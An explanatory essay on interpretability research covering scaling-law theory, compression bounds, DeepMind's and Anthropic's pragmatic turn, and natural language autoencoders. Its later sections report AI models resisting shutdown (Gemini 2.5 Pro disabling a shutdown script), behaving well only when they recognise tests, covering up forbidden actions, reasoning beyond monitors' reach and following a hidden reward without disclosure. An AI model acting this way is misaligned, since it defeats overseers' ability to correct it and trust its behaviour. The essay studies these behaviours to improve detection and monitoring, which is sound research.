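*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical version of Lillicrap and Kording's heavy tail. It proposes an explanation for why language models' loss falls along a smooth curve, called a power law, as the models grow. The paper supposes that a network learns separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which it has either learned or not, and that it learns the most frequently used quanta first.

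Suppose that each prediction depends on one quantum, and that the kth most common is needed with probability

pₖ = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

where ζ(1+α) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Predictions have an average loss of b before the network learns the relevant quantum and a after. If it has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

Lₙ = a(p₁ + … + pₙ) + b(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

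The sum of k^−(1+α) over all k above n is close to the area under the same curve, which is n^−α / α. Therefore

Lₙ − a ≈ (b − a) / (α ζ(1+α)) × n^−α

The excess loss is proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the size of the network, so the excess loss follows a power law in size with the same exponent. If a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn each quantum, the excess loss follows a power law in the amount of data, with the slightly smaller exponent α/(1+α).

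Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for six of the Pythia language models. With that exponent, multiplying the number of quanta by ten removes only 17% of the excess loss, and halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta. The formula can also be used to calculate how many quanta are needed to cover a given share of all predictions.

| Share of predictions covered | Quanta needed |
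|---|---|
| Half | about 2,400 |
| Three quarters | about 10 million |
| Nine tenths | about 600 billion |

If language is like this, a rough account of a model could be fairly short, but an accurate one would need a list that grows in proportion to the model's size. Michaud and colleagues nevertheless see the hypothesis as good news. If it is correct, they write, understanding a network amounts to enumerating its quanta, which researchers could perhaps then translate into something like code.

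### Other ways to get the same curve

The model works on a task designed to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 puzzles, each of which required determining whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Some puzzles appeared much more often than others. The networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, at different times, but the average loss fell smoothly.

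The evidence from language is weaker. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped tokens whose loss would respond similarly to changes in the weights. Many groups reflected a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicts that group size should fall as a power of rank, with an exponent of −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that the quanta found this way often don't match skills that people can interpret.

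Power laws can also arise without a tail of mechanisms. If you approximate one full wave of a sine curve with n straight lines, the largest error is about 5/n², which is a power law even though the curve is simple to describe. An older theory of neural networks uses a similar approach to derive the exponent from the number of dimensions of the data. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law from the barriers between successive solutions during training, without assuming that the frequencies of skills follow one. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a heavy tail of subtasks, but predicts that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel.

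Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. On most tokens, loss improved at several model sizes instead of one, so each prediction would have to depend on several quanta. So although a long tail would produce a smooth loss curve, the curve is poor evidence that the tail exists. Recent papers still use their model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a more expressive network design might learn more efficiently, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain the limits of repeating the same text, which creates no new rare skills.

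Even a real tail of skills might have a short description if the skills build on one another. For example, raising a number to the eighth power is the same as squaring three times. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) add such dependencies to the theory in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They suggest that language has a small set of widely used routines and a rapidly growing number of specialised ones composed from them.

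They trained a small transformer to turn numerals into words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six", and tried to recover such routines from it. From snapshots of its training, they built a substitute with 13 quanta and 35.7% as many parameters. The substitute gave the same next word as the original 84.7% of the time. The compression is modest, given that a short program solves the task perfectly. They wrote such a program, with 20 subroutines, and trained a network with the same structure. This network converted 97.8% of test numbers correctly, compared with 84.2% for an ordinary transformer of similar size.

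Ordinary transformers had particular trouble with zeros inside a number, as in 3002, which were rare among the 300 training examples. A network can therefore be more complicated than its data requires because it hasn't learned the general rule. Minniti and colleagues have not tested their method on natural language, where nobody knows the program in advance.

### Compressed networks that nobody can read

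In bits, at least, large language models compress well. One line of evidence comes from generalization bounds, which are mathematical guarantees about performance beyond the examples measured. There are few short descriptions, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if one of them fitted a huge body of text by luck. For an error rate, the bound is roughly

expected error ≤ measured error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

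where C is the size of the compressed model in bits, m is the number of tokens, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave language models their first error bounds better than random guessing, but the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to usable models by counting tokens instead of documents. Its bounds are for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with each weight rounded to about 2 bits, and use 1.2 trillion tokens of text. The smallest model, with 7 billion weights, takes about 14 billion bits, so the second term adds about 6 percentage points. Its top guess for the next token is guaranteed to be wrong at most 47.5% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing.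 For the model with 70 billion weights, the second term is about 20 points and the guaranteed maximum error is 58.3%.

The guarantee covers new continuations of passages in the data, not entirely new passages. It also gets weaker for larger models, because rounding uses bits for every weight, whether or not training stored anything in it.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by encoding the training instead of the weights. A student model generates random samples of text, and a teacher model trained on real data picks one for the student to train on. The code records only which sample the teacher picked. The receiver starts with the same untrained student and the same random number generator, so it can regenerate each chosen sample and repeat the training. If the student's and teacher's predictions agree, almost any sample is suitable, so recording the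 choice takes very few bits. If their predictions differ by 10 bits, it takes a little over 10 bits.

For models trained with an efficient balance of size and data, the code took about 1 bit per parameter. Among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes, so the number of weights is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. For models with billions of parameters, the codes also gave better guarantees than rounding did.

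A billion-parameter model compressed in this way takes about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Like the photograph labels in the prequential code, these bits determine the network without describing any of its mechanisms. The result weakens one reason for pessimism, because the weights hold much less information than their number suggests. But nobody has a method for turning such a short description into a readable one.

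Compression also affects rules and arbitrary content differently. Lotfi and colleagues trained small models on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and others random. As the researchers rounded the weights more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences far sooner than the formula-generated ones. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's distinction between balloons and tic-tac-toe, and suggests that a single network can contain both kinds of content.

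### Explanations that assume a knowledgeable reader

The Principle of Explanatory Optimism seems directly opposed to Lillicrap and Kording's position. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligent system. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form, and call for others to make the principle precise and then prove or refute it. The principle would be false if networks depended heavily on what they call alien concepts, which no translation could make understandable to people.

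The principle allows readers plenty of time, notes and other aids, and sets no limit on the length of an explanation. Someone with enough time could understand each of a billion facts about things like balloons. So Lillicrap and Kording could be right that capable networks have no short description, even if people could understand every part of them.

A more specific argument for optimism is that people's own concepts already compress the same data well. Language models learn from text that people wrote using those concepts, so organising knowledge in a similar way would help a model. Sceptics reply that the network is already a compressed version of a complicated world and can't be compressed much further.

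Both points can hold, because description length depends on what the reader already knows. The label "balloon" is only a few bytes long, but it conveys the rubber, the clowns and the song to someone who knows about balloons. An explanation can use such labels to refer to what the reader knows, and needs extra length only where the model's version differs. Human concepts are therefore very useful for explaining models trained on human text, but less so for a system such as AlphaZero, which was trained without human games.

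### The training recipe as an explanation

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers understand a network best through its design, its learning rule and the objective it was trained on. All three can be described in a few pages, and changing them has predictable and useful effects.

For AlphaZero, the training recipe is a short description of the whole network, because the program generates its own data from the rules of the game. For a language model, the recipe is short only if we don't count the training data. Without compression, 1.2 trillion tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 take about 18 trillion bits, 160 times as many as 7 billion weights at 16 bits each.

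Even a complete training recipe doesn't explain how the network computes an answer. Nobody can work out from AlphaZero's learning algorithm why it chooses one move over another, except by repeating the training and running the trained network. Small changes in the recipe can also lead to different mechanisms, as when the strength of attention determined whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza. A recipe can, however, explain why a network learned one kind of solution rather than another. For example, weight decay accounts for the switch from memorised sums to rotation.

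In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues want to turn such explanations into a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics. They point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, to limits such as infinite width, and to regularities that recur across network designs, including the power laws that loss follows. The theory would predict averages and other coarse statistics, much as the physics of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. They say it should not try to describe everything, and they expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability as physics complements biology.

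Lillicrap and Kording had rejected the comparison with gases for brains, because atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime's experience. The objection applies to a language model's stored facts, but not to everything in a network. In the networks that add, for example, one formula can stand in for hundreds of neurons. Learning mechanics also has a more limited goal, because a theory can predict a model's average loss without predicting what the model will say about a particular topic.

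How much a long description should discourage people depends on what they want from it. Lucius Bushnaq, who helped develop parameter decomposition, has compared interpretability to understanding a car. For now, he wants a basic understanding of combustion engines, not a description of every plate and cable in a Toyota Corolla, and he doesn't regard the trade-off between the blueprint's length and its accuracy as a central issue. On this view, millions of peculiar facts are no obstacle as long as the machinery for storing and using them follows a few general principles.

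Jason Gross, the lead author of the work on compact proofs, replied that Bushnaq was measuring the wrong length. He argued that the thing to compress is the full record of running the network on every training example, rather than the list of weights. Floating-point arithmetic already supplies the basic building blocks, and a complete record of the computation would in principle convince a patient reader, so the remaining difficulty is making that record short enough for a person to hold in mind.

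That record is far longer than the weights. A model with 7 billion weights performs about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, or about 10²² over 1.2 trillion tokens. An explanation could contain more numbers than the network and still be an enormous compression by Gross's standard, but only if it lets people draw conclusions about many inputs without running them all. The transcoders that researchers use to trace circuits don't yet do this, since running one on every text takes more computation than running the original model.

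## Google DeepMind and Anthropic: safety goals without a full explanation

Many researchers want to explain networks to make AI safer. testingthewaters quotes a 2021 paper in which Anthropic's researchers hoped that reverse engineering would help explain current models' safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in future models. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since turned to problems that don't require a full explanation. Some of their reasons are evidence about whether a network's computation can be compressed, but others would apply even if a short explanation existed.

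### Google DeepMind's change of plan

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and then looks for a test on current models that can stand in for that problem. In one such test, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other researchers try to discover it.

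The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features. It came to regret this measure because nobody knew what a somewhat lower error would let people do. The researchers learned more from testing SAEs on practical tasks, where the results were mostly disappointing. They had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better, but these mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at removing chosen knowledge from a model. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features for whether a model knows facts about a person. The team concluded that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better by collecting examples of it than by using SAEs.

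The announcement also lists obstacles to full reverse engineering:

- Dictionaries leave a significant error that shows no sign of going away.
- Superposition may spread concepts across several layers.
- Other components compensate when researchers ablate one, which makes the results hard to read.
- Models now reason at length and use tools, so there is much more computation to explain.
- Networks designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the largest models.

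Only the dictionary error is direct evidence about compressibility, and it counts mainly against dictionaries. Compensation between components makes an explanation harder to test but not necessarily longer, and the drawbacks of interpretable networks aren't evidence about ordinary ones. The team claims only that the ambitious aim is one uncertain option among several, not that it is impossible.

The researchers also think AGI could plausibly arrive within two to five years, so they especially value work that would produce useful results by then. They would keep much the same approach even if they had 20 years, because they believe research moves faster when frequent tests can reveal mistakes.

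### Anthropic's change of plan

Lindsey gave mostly practical reasons in an announcement a year later. People can often catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, monitoring will have to rely more on activations. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic's team now spends much of its effort finding out why.

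These reasons show that researchers need partial explanations soon, but they leave open whether full ones are possible. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. That difficulty deserves some weight because the team worked towards a complete account for years, but it is mainly evidence about the methods they tried.

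### How complete an explanation each goal needs

Ruling out every hidden danger is the most demanding goal. Amodei hoped in 2025 that interpretability would help people bound the range of a model's possible errors, and such a bound has to hold for every input. Suppose a model writes insecure code only after one phrase. If an explanation covers 99.9% of 12 million features, it leaves out 12,000, and the feature for that phrase could be one of them. Researchers therefore can't rule out the danger unless they can show that the omitted features couldn't cause the behaviour, whatever those features represent. Gross and colleagues proved guarantees of this general kind, but only for tiny networks.

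Finding a suspected trait takes far less than a full explanation of the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers compared its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to get a steering vector for "this is a test". When they subtracted this vector from the activations while the model ran, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. SAEs did no better than this vector. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named this work among the cases that had most influenced his thinking.

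Nobody had explained how the model recognised tests, but a single direction was enough to show that the 0% was misleading, because the trait affected many situations rather than only rare ones. A search that finds nothing is less informative, because the model could have other ways of recognising a test, each with its own direction, and subtracting one would leave the others in place.

An incomplete account of a model's computation can also be enough to explain an incident. Google DeepMind's team studied cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems and learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers found from its written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated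 in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, it always complied.

An explanation of one incident can leave out every fact and rule that played no part in it. Such an explanation is hard to give when a decision has hundreds of small causes. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare this to a driver who can't say why they chose one of two similar parking spaces. Even then, investigators may find one change that would have prevented the action, which is often what they want to know.

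A monitor watches a model in use and only has to tell bad behaviour from good often enough to help. It can be a linear probe, which takes very little extra compute because the model has already computed the activation. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless conversations, that leaves 10,000 to check. A monitor will also miss some cases because unusual situations are so varied. This is tolerable if other safeguards catch them, but less so when an attacker searches for those situations. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but that these aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

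### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced such a tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method at about the same time. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's list of features with ordinary prose.

1. The model under study reads a text, and researchers record its activation at one token, about two thirds of the way through the layers.
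2. A second model, the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, usually a few short paragraphs.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the activations come from. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train it to produce Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to the activation's token, and train the reconstructor to predict the activations from these summaries. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can closely reproduce the original activation. A penalty for straying too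 far from the verbalizer's earlier way of writing helps keep the descriptions readable.

The score is the share of variance recovered:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

The score is about 0.3–0.4 after the training on summaries and rises to 0.6–0.8 by the end. The remaining error of 20–40% is similar to that of the GPT-4 dictionaries, although the models and layers differ. The method first scales every activation to the same length, so the score doesn't reflect any information carried by the length.

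Each description is easy to read, but the NLA that produces it consists of a full copy of the model and two thirds of another, so it has about 1.7 times as many weights as the model. Like a transcoder, an NLA gives short accounts of single cases but does not reduce the whole network to a short explanation.

### What the descriptions got right

In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that language long before the model began writing in it, and often before anything in the question suggested it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an answer still in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

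In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and circuit tracing supported this.

The researchers also used the descriptions in experiments. For the couplet about the rabbit, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd.

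A second experiment is more convincing because the edit did not contain the word the researchers wanted the model to produce. A hidden instruction revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference at a single token, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

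Anthropic also tested whether AI agents with an NLA could find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. According to the website Noqta, these agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the data that had caused the misalignment. The gain is large, but they still failed at least 85% of the time, so their failure to find a hidden motive can't show that a model has none.

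### What a readable but lossy summary establishes

The descriptions contain many false claims. For one text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while the quality of the writing declined. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

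Such errors survive training because a wrong detail on the right theme can still help the reconstructor. For example, naming the wrong king from a dynasty still indicates the dynasty. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

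The descriptions seem to carry information in their meaning, since paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. This eases the worry that the verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a private code hidden in the wording.

A good score still doesn't show that the description captures what the model is thinking. Much of an activation reflects the text the model has just read, so a summary of that text would reconstruct part of the activation. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's thinking this way. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false. If the input is a baking recipe and the description is about dogs, the description is probably wrong about the computation, but nobody can rule out that the model represents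 dogs there.

For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested indirectly whether NLAs detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description mentioned a test. According to Noqta, the rates were 16% for tests of destructive coding, 26% for a coding benchmark and under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Making the tests more realistic lowered the rate. The method also flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing tests. The measure therefore tracks something related to suspicion, though it may miss many cases.

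A description that mentions deception is a reason to investigate, but the absence of any mention is little reassurance, because the deception could be in the part of the activation that the description missed. Descriptions also cover only what is present at one point in the network, not how the network computed it. Still, they led the researchers to the faulty training examples, which were real, so *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes too far when it concludes that NLAs fail for both understanding and monitoring. Its reasons are that nobody can trace a claim to a part of the activation and that the verbalizer can describe thoughts that aren't there.

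### Should researchers still aim for a full explanation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the ambitious aim was mistaken from the start. An advanced model's weights take terabytes to store, while a person can work with an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If that much compression were possible, they reason, the model itself could probably be far smaller.

This is a convincing argument that a whole frontier model can't be explained in one paragraph, which would be a billion times shorter than the weights. But an explanation a thousand times shorter than the weights would still be a great success, and it would fill gigabytes. A network may also need its size more for learning an algorithm than for running it. For example, the network that adds modulo 113 has 227,000 weights, but its algorithm can be written in a few lines.

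Their point about edge cases is harder to answer. A shorter explanation keeps the general patterns and drops the exceptions, where the risks often are. They recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and uses them to detect or change the trait. But a single pattern for honesty is an even shorter description than a dictionary, so it leaves out more exceptions. The method helps with finding and changing traits but does not make it easier to rule out danger.

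Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on GPT-4's dictionaries and on weight-sparse transformers, defended the ambitious aim in December 2025. He argued that understanding mechanisms matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model could be well-meaning or only pretending to be. He compared it to inspecting a running program with a debugger instead of guessing from a few printed messages. Gao also expects knowledge of mechanisms to carry over better to future models, and regards the shrinking size of faithful circuits as a measure of progress. Google DeepMind's team would instead judge such work by what people can do with it.

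In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. Both points have historical support, but neither helps determine whether a short explanation of a network exists.

### Explanations that no person needs to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants mathematical explanations that an algorithm can find and use, whether or not anyone understands them. One intended use is to estimate the chance of a rare disaster. If a model does something catastrophic in one conversation out of a billion, a test of a million conversations has only a 0.1% chance of catching it, but it would happen about once in a billion real conversations. An explanation might allow a good estimate before the event happens. Another intended use is to detect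 when a model behaves normally on a new input for an unusual reason.

AI systems can also read much more than people. A person would need about four years to read the labels for 12 million features, while a language model that takes in a million tokens at once could read them in about 160 batches. AI agents already write descriptions of neurons. If danger always came from a single feature, an AI system could check each one.

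Combinations of features are much harder to check, because twelve million features form nearly 300 million trillion groups of three. If a dangerous behaviour depends on how features interact, even a fast AI reader needs some general rule that covers many combinations. An explanation for AI readers therefore doesn't have to be a short list, but it still needs structure.

People would also have to decide whether to believe an AI reader's conclusions, which is difficult if the reader may have the same faults as the model it examines. A proof avoids this problem because a simple program can check each step. But the shorter proofs that Gross and colleagues found gave much weaker guarantees.

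ARC also wants explanations to be short, and its standard for the AlgZoo networks counts their length in bits. It doesn't require that people be able to understand them, but short explanations are still hard to find, and ARC doesn't yet have one that meets its standard for the network of 432 weights.
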